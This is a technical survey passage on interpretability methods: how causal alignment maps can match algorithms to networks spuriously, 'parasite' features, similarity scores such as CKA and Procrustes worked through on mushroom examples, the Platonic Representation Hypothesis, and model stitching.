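The simplest map leaves the activations unchanged, so it works only if each variable has its own neurons. A rotation works if each variable has its own directions in activation space, which may combine many neurons. A non-linear map can handle more complicated arrangements. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, fixes how many positions each variable gets and trains a rotation to make the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. The network does not change during this training.

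### Why an unrestricted map can always succeed

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
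4. The network has enough layers and neurons to lay out the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

These conditions are fairly mild. The paper proves that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if we ignore numerical rounding.

The proof constructs a map that carries out the algorithm's computation itself. Different inputs produce different activations, so we can number each input and choose φ so that every position in the new list encodes the whole input. Suppose A A B C is number 17 and D E F F is number 42. An ordinary run on the base then has 17 in every position. After we swap the left answer, the list has 42 in the position for the left pair and 17 everywhere else.

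This mixed list never occurs in an ordinary run, so we can choose what φ⁻¹ does with it. From 42 and 17 we can tell that neither pair matches, so the algorithm would output "true". We therefore let φ⁻¹ map the list to activations that make the network output "true", which exist by the third condition. Small changes to these activations leave the output the same, so there are infinitely many to choose from, and enough to give every mixed list its own activations that never occur in an ordinary run. This keeps φ invertible. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

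The network contributes very little to this match. It has to keep the inputs distinct and be able to produce each output, but the map contains a lookup table for everything in between. Bob's encrypted observation raised a similar problem for natural latents. Interventions were supposed to show that a network both records a distinction and uses it, but they can't show this if the map is allowed to perform the computation that uses the distinction.

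### Perfect scores from untrained networks

A perfect map might exist even if no one can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train one. They first used a small network that solved the matching task over 99 percent of the time. With linear maps, the score for the algorithm that compares both pairs fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the separate answers are hard to manipulate there. With a non-linear map, the scores were nearly perfect in all three layers, so the apparent evidence about where the network stores its answers disappeared. The most complex map also scored over 80 percent on networks with random weights.

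Another experiment used networks that the researchers had trained to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)" by following a known algorithm. Here a, b and c each record whether a pair of items matches. The first algorithm computes the two expressions in brackets and joins them with "or". The second computes "a or c" and joins it to b with "and". The two always give the same answer but have different intermediate variables. When the researchers trained a network on the first algorithm, linear maps in the layer trained to hold its intermediate variables gave that algorithm a nearly perfect score and the second about 75 percent. When they trained a network on the second algorithm instead, the first scored about 65 percent. Non-linear maps almost eliminated the difference in both cases.

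One experiment tested Pythia, a family of language models, on completing sentences like "Ann and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the answer is "Ann". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other person's name. Models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learned the task. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of all four sizes, up to 410 million parameters.

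The theorem assumes that a network solves the task, so it does not cover these untrained models. The score counts only runs with a swap. Without a swap, φ⁻¹ undoes φ, so the map can't correct the network's ordinary answers. A swap can create activations that the network would never produce on its own, and the map can then make them lead to the right answer.

Training did reduce how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to learn the task at about step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers scored close to 100 percent both before and throughout training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later, and linear maps came close to one only when the model was fully trained. A plausible explanation is that training leads the model to store the variable in a simpler form. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify concluding that the trained model represents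 the variable linearly, though they find the conclusion tempting. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task too.

The maps were sometimes hard to learn. One candidate algorithm for the matching task stores the first item until the last step. Its score stayed near 50 percent even with non-linear maps, although a perfect map exists if the theorem's conditions hold. A map trained on only 1,000 swaps scored over 99 percent on those swaps, but with 1.28 million it could not exceed 55 percent even on its training data. A map of limited size can memorise a small set of swaps but not a huge one, which gives some protection against false matches.

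### Parasite features

Restricting the maps to linear ones rules out the lookup table in the proof, but not every false match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes false matches that need only two directions in activation space. One direction separates the inputs by some feature, and moving along the other changes the output. A map can link these two directions even if the network never links them.

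Their main example is an invented grammar rule under which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the man is" but "the woman are". No competent model of English follows this rule. Adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections would leave such a model's behaviour unchanged, because the neuron would play no part in choosing the verb.

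A rotation can still find the rule, as in this made-up example. Suppose the new neuron is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". A second number controls the verb, which is singular when that number is below 0 and plural when it is above 0. Both words are singular, so the second number is −0.5 for each. The map treats the sum of the two numbers as the variable to swap and leaves their difference alone.

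| Run | Gender | Verb number | Sum | Difference (gender − verb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: man | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Source: woman | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Base with the source's sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The verb number is now positive, so the model produces "are", as the invented rule predicts for a feminine subject. If we swap in the other direction, the verb stays singular, as the rule also predicts. The same kind of conversion correctly separated L from R in the matching task.

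The rotation worked because the two genders were far enough apart. If the neuron recorded them as −0.3 and 0.3, the swap would move the verb number only to −0.2 and the verb would stay singular. Other linear maps can amplify the difference. For a swap of one position, every invertible linear map changes the activations h as follows:

h′ = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

Here r is the direction in which the map reads the difference between the two runs, and w is the direction in which it writes that difference into the base. A rotation has to read and write in the same direction, but a general linear map only needs r · w = 1, so it can read gender and write gender plus any multiple of verb number. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever the two genders are far enough apart relative to the variation within each. They prove a similar result for rotations under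 stricter conditions.

Real models don't need an artificial neuron, because they already record many features irrelevant to a given output. The researchers tested rotations and a slightly more flexible linear map, which rotates the activations and then applies a further linear map to two of the resulting numbers. In the language model Qwen2-1.5b, the best swap with the flexible map multiplied the odds of the verb form predicted by the invented rule over the other form by about 17, and the best swap with a rotation multiplied them by about 8. In GPT2-medium, both kinds of map achieved a factor of about 12, so rotations may find parasites there too. For comparison, the best swap for the genuine rule that plural subjects take plural verbs had a factor of about 74 in a third model, Pythia-1b.

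### Carrying the one

Two-digit addition is a more worrying case because the algorithm is plausible, whereas nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number. The algorithm adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and uses a separate variable to record whether to carry a one. For example, 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't. If we replace the carry value in the first sum with the one from the second, the answer should fall from 91 to 81.

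Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, solves 99.1 percent of such sums. Sutter, Yao and colleagues could not find a working carry variable using rotations, but they could using the more flexible linear map. When they removed the two dimensions they had found with the map, accuracy fell only to 98.8 percent. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12 percent on average. The model evidently relied little on the two dimensions found with the map, although this isn't conclusive because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

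In a second, more persuasive check, the researchers trained maps in which the carry changed the answer by 1, 2, and so on up to 9, instead of the correct 10. All of these scored at least 96.6 percent. There is no reason for a model to add 3 when it carries a one, so the high score for 10 is weak evidence that the model uses the carry variable the map found. The model may still have a carry variable represented non-linearly.

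Parasites could mislead someone who wants to know whether a network preserves a distinction that matters. Suppose a network warns about mushrooms with red caps, because every deadly mushroom it has seen had one. It also records each mushroom's species, but never uses this to decide whether to warn. A map that links species to warnings could give a high score to the algorithm "identify the species, then warn if it is deadly", even though the network would give no warning about a deadly species with a white cap.

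### Which maps to allow

Each of these scores is the best that any allowed map achieves. Allowing more maps can only raise it, and with no restriction it reaches 100 percent for almost any pair of network and algorithm. Any distance that we minimise over translation maps has the same problem. We can conclude little from it until we restrict the maps and measure how well the allowed ones do when the network does not implement the algorithm. For example, a score of 97 percent for the carry variable is little evidence that the network computes that variable, because false versions of it score about as well.

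The obvious restriction is to use only linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks represent variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, though they cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose representations are clearly non-linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues accept linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear representations. But if the test assumes linearity, a good score can't be used as evidence for it.

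Another remedy is to penalise complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes, because a complex probe can also memorise the answers. Some proposed testing how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels, and others proposed counting the bits needed to describe the probe and its remaining errors. A lookup table would do badly on the second test because it takes many bits to describe. Sutter, Minder and colleagues think these ideas could apply to alignment maps, but point out that researchers never settled how much complexity to allow in probes. At a minimum, researchers can report scores for several levels of complexity and compare trained networks with untrained ones.

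Testing on new data catches some false matches. In the main experiment with Pythia, the test sentences were new, but their names could also appear in the training sentences. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained 410-million-parameter model, so its earlier perfect score had apparently depended on memorised names. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100 percent and the linear map did reasonably well.

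But testing on new data doesn't always expose a parasite. In another of Sutter, Yao and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was boring and terrible". They trained a map that made the judgement depend on whether the subject was entertainment or food, which should be irrelevant. On sentences made entirely from new nouns and adjectives, swapping the topic made the intended judgement 37 times more likely relative to the other. The model can tell food from entertainment even for words that weren't used to train the map, so the false connection generalises to those words too. Finding it takes other checks, such as removing the dimensions in question or trying to link the same feature to outputs it shouldn't affect.

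Defenders of the method reply that critics sometimes condemn legitimate interventions. Makelov and colleagues earlier described "interpretability illusions", in which a swap works by activating a normally dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues answered that these illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that an intervention can be faithful even if it partly uses directions that have no effect on the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues respond that their objection is different, because both directions in a parasite may be active in normal use. The match is false because it joins two directions that the model uses independently. They define this independence only informally, and offer conditions that they think are generally sufficient for it. This account is enough to reject a link between gender and verb number, but it may not settle cases where two features are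 related.

Geiger, Harding and Icard tie the disagreement about linearity to the question of which operations on a network count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. On this view, the claim "this network computes the carry" is incomplete until someone specifies which maps may be used to find the carry. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) likewise warns that an observed effect may reflect the intervention procedure. Neither Sutter paper recommends abandoning the method. The 2025 paper advises choosing the maps case by case, and the 2026 paper supports trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail, as long as researchers check whether the connections they find are parasitic.

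## Two neural networks compared by their activations

To match a network with an algorithm, researchers must search for the part of the network that corresponds to each of the algorithm's variables. They can compare two networks more simply by showing both the same inputs, recording the activations at some layer of each, and calculating how similar the two sets of activations are.

The test for refinement of partitions doesn't help here because different inputs almost always produce different activations. Each network's activations therefore determine the other's, and the conditional entropy is zero in both directions. But if a neuron's activation is 2.000 for one mushroom and 2.001 for another, later layers may not be able to use the difference. Researchers therefore compare how far apart the inputs' activations are in each network and how they are arranged.

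### Four scores and what they ignore

X is a table of the first network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and Y is the corresponding table for the second network. We first subtract each column's average. The neurons of one network have no natural order or counterpart in the other, so a useful score has to ignore some differences between X and Y. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) classifies scores by which differences they ignore.

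Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. We calculate the distance between every pair of inputs in each network, then correlate the two lists of distances:

RSA = rank correlation of d_X(i,j) with d_Y(i,j), over all pairs of inputs i and j

With ordinary straight-line distances, RSA ignores rotations and changes of overall scale.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the first network's neurons and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for the next best pair of sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on. If the smaller network has D neurons, there are D correlations ρ, and the usual score is their average:

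CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_D) / D

CCA ignores every invertible linear map, including one that makes some features a thousand times stronger than others.

This can be too much to ignore. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, pointed out that no score with this property can give meaningful results when a network has more neurons than there are inputs. With that many neurons, a linear map can usually send the activations for the inputs to any other positions we like, so every network looks the same. They introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) to neural networks as an alternative. Its linear version is the one most people use:

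CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here each entry of XᵀY is the product of one neuron's activation in X and one neuron's activation in Y, summed over the inputs, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating a network's activations or scaling them all by the same factor doesn't change it, but other linear maps can.

Procrustes distance is what remains after we rotate or reflect one set of activations to fit the other as well as possible:

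Procrustes² = min over rotations Q of ‖XQ − Y‖²

It ignores only rotations and reflections. People often scale both tables to length 1 first so that it ignores overall scale too. If the networks have different numbers of neurons, we add columns of zeros to the smaller table.

### Four mushrooms, worked by hand

Suppose the inputs are four mushrooms, each either large or small and either deadly or safe. The first network records both features, but it records size twice as strongly as danger. The second network records only size.

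| Mushroom | Full network | Size-only network |
|---|---|---|
| Large, deadly | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Large, safe | (2, −1) | 1 |
| Small, deadly | (−2, 1) | −1 |
| Small, safe | (−2, −1) | −1 |

The columns already average zero. In the full network, the squares of the first neuron's activations add up to 16 and those of the second to 4, and the products of the two neurons cancel, so ‖XᵀX‖ = √(16² + 4²) = 16.49. For the size-only network, ‖YᵀY‖ = 4. Between the networks, the products with the size neuron add up to 8 and those with the danger neuron to 0, so ‖XᵀY‖² = 64. Therefore

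CKA = 64 / (16.49 × 4) = 0.97

The score is nearly perfect, but the second network can't tell a deadly mushroom from a safe one.

Two more networks help show what affects the scores. One records only danger, as 1 or −1. The other records both features with their strengths swapped, so a large, deadly mushroom is at (1, 2). The table compares each network with the full one. The Procrustes column gives the squared distance after scaling, where 0 is a perfect match and 2 is the maximum.

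| Second network | RSA | CCA | CKA | Procrustes² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size only | 0.87 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| Danger only | 0 | 1 | 0.24 | 1.11 |
| Both, strengths swapped | 0.50 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

RSA, CKA and Procrustes all rate the size-only network as closest to the full one. They rate the network with swapped strengths as further away, even though it has lost nothing and a linear map would turn it back into the full network. CCA gives every network a perfect score because it averages over the smaller of the two neuron counts. Dividing by the larger count would be better, since it would lower the score to ½ for either single-feature network and leave it at 1 for the network with swapped strengths. However, losing danger would still lower the score by the same amount as losing size.

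All four scores are also symmetric. The size-only network and the full network have a CKA of 0.97 in either order, so the score doesn't show which is finer. One variant, projection-weighted CCA, takes its weights from the first network, so its score can change when we swap the two. But the weights depend on how prominent each correlated feature is, not on which network makes more distinctions. In this example, the variant gives each single-feature network a score of 1 with the full network in either order.

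### An average over tasks

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) explains CKA scores in terms of tasks. A task gives each input a target number, such as 1 for deadly and −1 for safe. A linear readout approximates the targets with a weighted sum of a network's neuron activations, subject to a penalty on large weights. For each task, we can measure how well the best readouts from the two networks agree by multiplying their outputs together, input by input. Harvey and colleagues prove that when the targets for different inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, CKA is the average of this agreement over tasks, scaled so that a network agrees perfectly with itself.

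For the mushrooms, four tasks are enough to represent this average. The first two are to report size and to report danger. In the third, every mushroom has the same target. In the fourth, the target is 1 for a mushroom that is large and deadly or small and safe, and −1 otherwise. Neither network can produce any output for the third or fourth task.

| Task | Full network's readout | Size-only network's readout |
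|---|---|---|
| Large or small | ±4 | ±1 |
| Deadly or safe | ±1 | 0 |

The agreement between the networks is 4 × 1 = 4 on size and 0 on danger. The full network's agreement with itself is 16 + 1 = 17, and the size-only network's is 1, so CKA is again 4/√(17 × 1) = 0.97. Because danger contributes only 1 of the 17, a network can omit it entirely and lose only 3 percent of the score.

Conditional entropy gives little weight to rare distinctions. CKA usually does too, because rare distinctions add little to the variation in the activations. It also gives little weight to a distinction that the network represents weakly, even one that applies to half the inputs. CCA corresponds to a penalty on the size of the readout's output rather than its weights, so weak features and weak noise count as much as strong features.

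Harvey and colleagues also derive scores for the best and worst tasks. The worst-case score is too strict, although it sounds safer than the average, as it did for decisions about mushrooms. It is 0 for the full and size-only networks, but also when we compare the full network with itself, because there are tasks that the full network can't do at all. They also mention the possibility of fixing the tasks in advance, which is more useful. For example, anyone who cares about poison can use the single task "deadly or safe" and find no agreement between the full network and the size-only one.

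Procrustes distance is provably stricter than the average difference between the two networks' readouts across tasks. If the Procrustes distance is small, the average difference must be small too. But the average difference can be small even when the Procrustes distance is large, if the networks differ slightly in many directions at once. A small average difference also doesn't rule out a large difference on one task.

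### Finding out which network is finer

The simplest directed measure is linear regression. We predict each network's activations from the other's and report the proportion of the variation explained:

R²(X→Y) = 1 − min over W of ‖Y − XW‖² / ‖Y‖²

The full network predicts the size-only network perfectly, so R² is 1. In the other direction, size accounts for 16 of the 20 units of variation in the full network, so R² is 0.8. The lower figure shows that the full network has a distinction the size-only network lacks. For the danger-only network, the figures are 1 and 0.2. For the network with swapped strengths, they are 1 in both directions, as they should be.

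The two directions are easy to mix up. Klabunde and colleagues' survey equates two expressions for this score, but the first measures how well R predicts R′ and the second measures how well R′ predicts R. For our full and size-only networks, the first is 1 and the second is 0.8.

Regression has limits too. The 0.8 and 0.2 still reflect the strength of each feature, not its importance. With more neurons than inputs, regression can fit anything, so we have to test it on new inputs. It also misses distinctions in one network that can be computed from the other only with a non-linear formula. Suppose a network has one neuron that is 1 for mushrooms that are large and deadly or small and safe, and −1 for the rest. The full network determines this neuron, but the best linear prediction has an R² of 0.

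In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) treat the similarity of two networks as dependent on what counts as usable information. Two networks may differ in the information a linear readout can extract but not in what a more flexible one can. In all 12,459 of their comparisons between layers of 58 trained image classifiers, the similarity score rose when they allowed rotations with scaling instead of rotations alone, and rose again when they allowed any linear map with a shift. They tested CKA and RSA in simpler networks, where the score for rotations with scaling accounted for 94 percent of the variation in CKA and 91 percent of the variation in RSA.

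Almudévar and Ortega recommend using the lower of the two directed scores, because they want to know whether two networks are equivalent. Their rule would give a low score to a network that refines the reference network and adds a lot more, so it isn't suitable for testing refinement.

Information imbalance is a directed measure that doesn't assume a linear relationship. Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, designed it for data sets in general, but it works for anything that gives distances between the same items, including two networks. For each item we find its nearest neighbour according to A. We then rank all the other items by their distance from it according to B, and look up that neighbour's rank:

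Δ(A→B) = (2/N) × average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A

N is the number of items. If being close in A guarantees being close in B, the ranks are small and Δ is near 0. If A is unrelated to B, the average rank is about N/2 and Δ is about 1.

Four mushrooms are too few for this comparison, so suppose there are a great many, which vary in colour and in the compass direction in which they lean. One network records both features and another records only colour. Place each feature on a circle of length 1. Two mushrooms that are neighbours in both features are also close in colour, so Δ(both→colour) is near 0. But the nearest mushroom in colour may lean in any direction, so its distance t from the first mushroom in both features is equally likely to be anything from 0 to ½. A proportion πt² of all the mushrooms are closer. The average of πt² is π/12, and Δ(colour→both) is twice that, π/6,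 or about 0.52.

A pair of imbalances can distinguish four kinds of relationship between A and B. Both imbalances are near 0 if A and B are equivalent and near 1 if they are unrelated. If only one is near 0, either A contains B or B contains A. If both are in between, A and B share some information but each also has some of its own, as we would expect when two models cross-cut. Glielmo and colleagues tested this last case on random points with four coordinates, using the first three for one distance and the last three for the other.

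The loss of a faint feature is still hard to detect. If the first network records lean on a circle of length 0.1, Δ(colour→both) falls to about 0.05, which almost hides the loss of lean. Glielmo and colleagues found the same effect in a cloud of points that was a tenth as thick in one direction as in the other two. A distance that left out the thin direction was practically equivalent to one that used all three.

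### Tests with known answers

The networks so far were invented. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested the scores on real ones in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, looking for changes that clearly do or don't affect what a network can do. From the last-layer activations of BERT, a family of language models from Google, they deleted principal components, which are the independent directions of variation, starting with the weakest. After each deletion they trained a linear probe to judge whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They counted a score as detecting the damage once, by that score, the damaged and original activations were further apart than those of two BERT models trained from different random starting points.

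| Score | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The probe was right 80 percent of the time before any deletions, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So the network had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing before CKA changed notably. Ding and colleagues give much the same explanation as in the mushroom example. CKA depends on the squares of the variation in each direction, so the directions with the most variation dominate it.

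Projection-weighted CCA was the most sensitive to deletions, but it was also sensitive to differences that matter less. It measured a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different random initializations than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. Probe accuracy varies much more between layers than between initializations, so the distances between layers should have been larger.

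Ding and colleagues then checked how well each score ranked differences in accuracy. They used the score to measure the distance between each network in a collection and the most accurate one, then correlated that distance with the gap in accuracy between the two.

| What varied | Accuracy on | CKA | Procrustes | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer | Film reviews | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
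| Random start and deletions | Film reviews | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Random seed in final training | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Random seeds throughout | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Procrustes was the most consistent measure, but the last two rows are the most relevant to lost distinctions. The models in the third row did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on misleading sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. The scores partly predicted these differences, even though they were computed only from activations for ordinary sentences. In the last row, the scores had almost no predictive value.

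These results also favor general scores over a short list of tasks. Ding and colleagues point out that a few probes may miss differences nobody thought to test for, and that models with similar probe accuracy often behaved very differently on unfamiliar data. A general score can at least prompt someone to look for such differences.

A larger benchmark, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), gave less clear results. It tested 24 scores on 14 kinds of network and seven data sets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether a score tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether the score can separate networks by how they were trained: on true or random labels, with or without misleading shortcuts, and with more or less altered data. The last checks whether layers further apart in a network get lower similarity.

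No score did well on every kind of data. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best score for images is rarely used and counts how many nearest neighbours each input shares between the two networks. In the example results, CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy was 0.36 for an image network and −0.06 for BERT.

The shortcut test comes closest to testing whether two networks draw the same distinctions. Klabunde and colleagues added artificial features that always matched the correct label for some networks, but matched it only sometimes or at random for others, so the networks learned to rely on them to different degrees. They then checked whether each similarity measure rated networks with the same training as more alike. On a scale where 1 is perfect, CKA, RSA and Procrustes all scored 1.00 for an image network, but 0.38, 0.47 and 0.43 for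 BERT. The best measures for BERT, which were based on neighbours, reached only 0.64. So a measure that reliably detects reliance on different features in one kind of network may be nearly useless in another.

These tests check how well a score measures the similarity of two networks, not whether it can detect that one network makes every distinction the other makes, so a good result doesn't show that the score measures refinement.

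### Changing the score without changing behaviour

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, show that CKA can fall dramatically while a network goes on doing the same thing. They take a set of activations, make a copy, and move some of the points in the copy a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

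ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖average of the unmoved points‖² / (average of ‖x‖²) × √(effective dimension)

where ρ is the proportion of points left in place (or moved, if that is smaller, with the average then taken over the moved points at their original positions), and x is a point in the original. The effective dimension is 1 if all the variation is in one direction and higher if it is spread out.

Suppose we move the deadly mushrooms in the full network ever further from the safe ones. Half the points stay in place, so the first factor is 1. The safe mushrooms average (0, −1), whose squared length is 1, and the average squared length of all four is 5. The effective dimension is 1.47, and its square root is 1.21. The CKA therefore falls from 1 towards 1 × 1/5 × 1.21 = 0.24. The altered network still records size exactly as before and separates deadly mushrooms from safe ones more clearly, but its score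 is much lower than the 0.97 of the network that can't separate them at all.

Moving a single point can lower CKA even more. Suppose we copy the activations for 10,000 mushrooms, 2,500 of each kind, and move one mushroom's point in the copy. As that point moves farther away, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches 1.21/9,999, or about 0.0001. If the next layer ignores the direction of the move, the network's behaviour doesn't change.

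A similar effect also occurs without deliberate tampering. Davari and colleagues cite Nguyen and colleagues, who traced the high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant inputs. Davari and colleagues also give a general procedure for raising or lowering CKA with little effect on a network's behaviour.

CKA can't support a chain of comparisons either, because 1 − CKA doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. A network that records size and danger equally strongly is at distance 0.29 from the size-only network and 0.29 from the danger-only one, but those two are at distance 1 from each other. Procrustes distance is a metric, so it does satisfy the inequality.

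### Do networks converge on one representation?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks' representations converge as the networks become more capable, even when one is trained on images and another on text. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it, images and text are projections of the same underlying reality, and better models come closer to representing its structure. If the hypothesis were true, two advanced systems would be less likely to have cross-cutting ontologies. Much of the evidence was that similarity scores rose with the models' size and ability.

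Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why such scores rise even when networks have nothing in common. One is that chance correlations between neurons don't cancel out when there are many neurons and few inputs. If both networks have d neurons that produce independent random noise on n inputs, their CKA is about d/(n + d). The original comparisons used 1,024 inputs and up to eight times as many neurons, and at the largest size this formula gives 0.89. The chance score for real activations is lower, because their variation is concentrated in fewer directions, but it still rises with the number of neurons.

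The other reason is that deeper models have more chances to match by luck. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which takes 144 comparisons for two 12-layer models and 1,600 for two 40-layer models.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions among the images and repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers. They do this many times and set τ to the score that only 5 percent of the shuffled results exceed. A real score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if it is below τ. The adjusted Rand index is similar, but its zero point is the average score under shuffling rather than τ.

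Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Linear CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and at 0.45 after it. For Procrustes, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. But for a score based on each item's ten nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Chance agreement on neighbours is about 1 percent with 1,024 items and doesn't depend on width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between them. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

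This may be too narrow. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds agreement on relationships that span the whole data set as well as on close neighbours, in both image–text and video–text comparisons. The agreement weakens as the measure requires actual distances to match more closely. The two papers are consistent on that point, and both suggest that a claim of convergence is incomplete unless it specifies what is supposed to match.

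*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, casts more doubt on the idea that networks converge because they learn the same truths. It reports an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained ones, so training made them less alike. Trained models were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and the statistics of shared data. These results show that a CKA of 0.6 means little without the score for untrained networks, though they are not conclusive evidence against convergence because CKA is easily misleading.

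*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that correlations can't settle what a representation is about, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a neuron responds to deadly mushrooms and also to harmless ones with red caps, we can say that it represents "deadly" and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents "deadly or red" and is always right. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would have to consider how networks use their representations in tasks. Otherwise, a hundred networks could converge on "red cap" and match each other almost perfectly, yet all fail to detect a deadly mushroom with a white cap.

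## Two neural networks joined by model stitching

CKA and similar scores compare two networks' activations without checking whether either network could use the other's. Model stitching checks this by building a new network from the front of one and the back of the other. It takes four steps:

1. Choose a task with known right answers, such as labelling photographs, and a network B that performs it.
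2. Cut B at some layer and keep the back. Cut the other network, A, and keep the front.
3. Put a small new layer between the halves to translate A's activations into activations for B.
4. Train only the new layer, then test the combination on new inputs.

The result is the stitching penalty:

penalty = error of the stitched network − error of B

If the penalty is zero, B's later layers perform as well on A's activations as on B's own. The new layer is usually linear because a more powerful layer could learn the task itself, much as an unrestricted alignment map can carry out an algorithm.

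### The first stitched networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching layers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* and called the combined networks "Franken-CNNs". They attached the fronts of other networks to the back of AlexNet, an image classifier that mislabels 43 percent of test photographs from the ImageNet collection. Without a stitching layer, the error was over 99 percent. The table shows the error with a trained stitching layer for two fronts, one trained on ImageNet and the other on photographs of places.

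| Cut after layer | Front trained on ImageNet | Front trained on places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% |

The early layers are nearly interchangeable even between networks trained for different purposes, while the fifth is more specialised.

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) made model stitching a general tool for comparing networks. Image classifiers of the same design, trained from different random starting points, could be stitched together at any layer with a loss of at most about 3 percentage points in accuracy. The same was true of a classifier trained with labels and one that had learned most of its features without them. The CKA similarity between those two ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, depending on the layer.

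Stitching and CKA differed most when one network was better than the other. Bansal and colleagues attached the front of a network trained on 25,000 images to the back of one trained on 10,000, and the combination did better than the second network alone. CKA can show that two networks differ, but not that one is better, and it fell as low as 0 between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images. Bansal and colleagues also point out that adding a thousand neurons of random noise to a network lowers its CKA with the original, whereas a stitching layer can give those neurons zero weight.

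*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of choosing the stitching layer. Direct matching makes the translated activations as close as possible to those B would have produced for the same input. Task-loss matching trains the layer to make the stitched network's final answers good, regardless of how closely the translated activations match B's. Task-loss matching almost fully preserved the accuracy of one common design, while direct matching worked at many layers but failed badly at several.

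A good stitch is possible even when CKA is low. When the stitching layer was trained on the task loss, CKA between the translated activations and B's own fell as performance rose. Csiszárik and colleagues then stitched a network to itself and trained the stitching layer to lower CKA without losing accuracy. CKA dropped below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 for stitched pairs of separately trained networks of the same type, and accuracy hardly changed. A high score may still be informative, since *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, can be used to bound the error after stitching.

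### Why the direction matters

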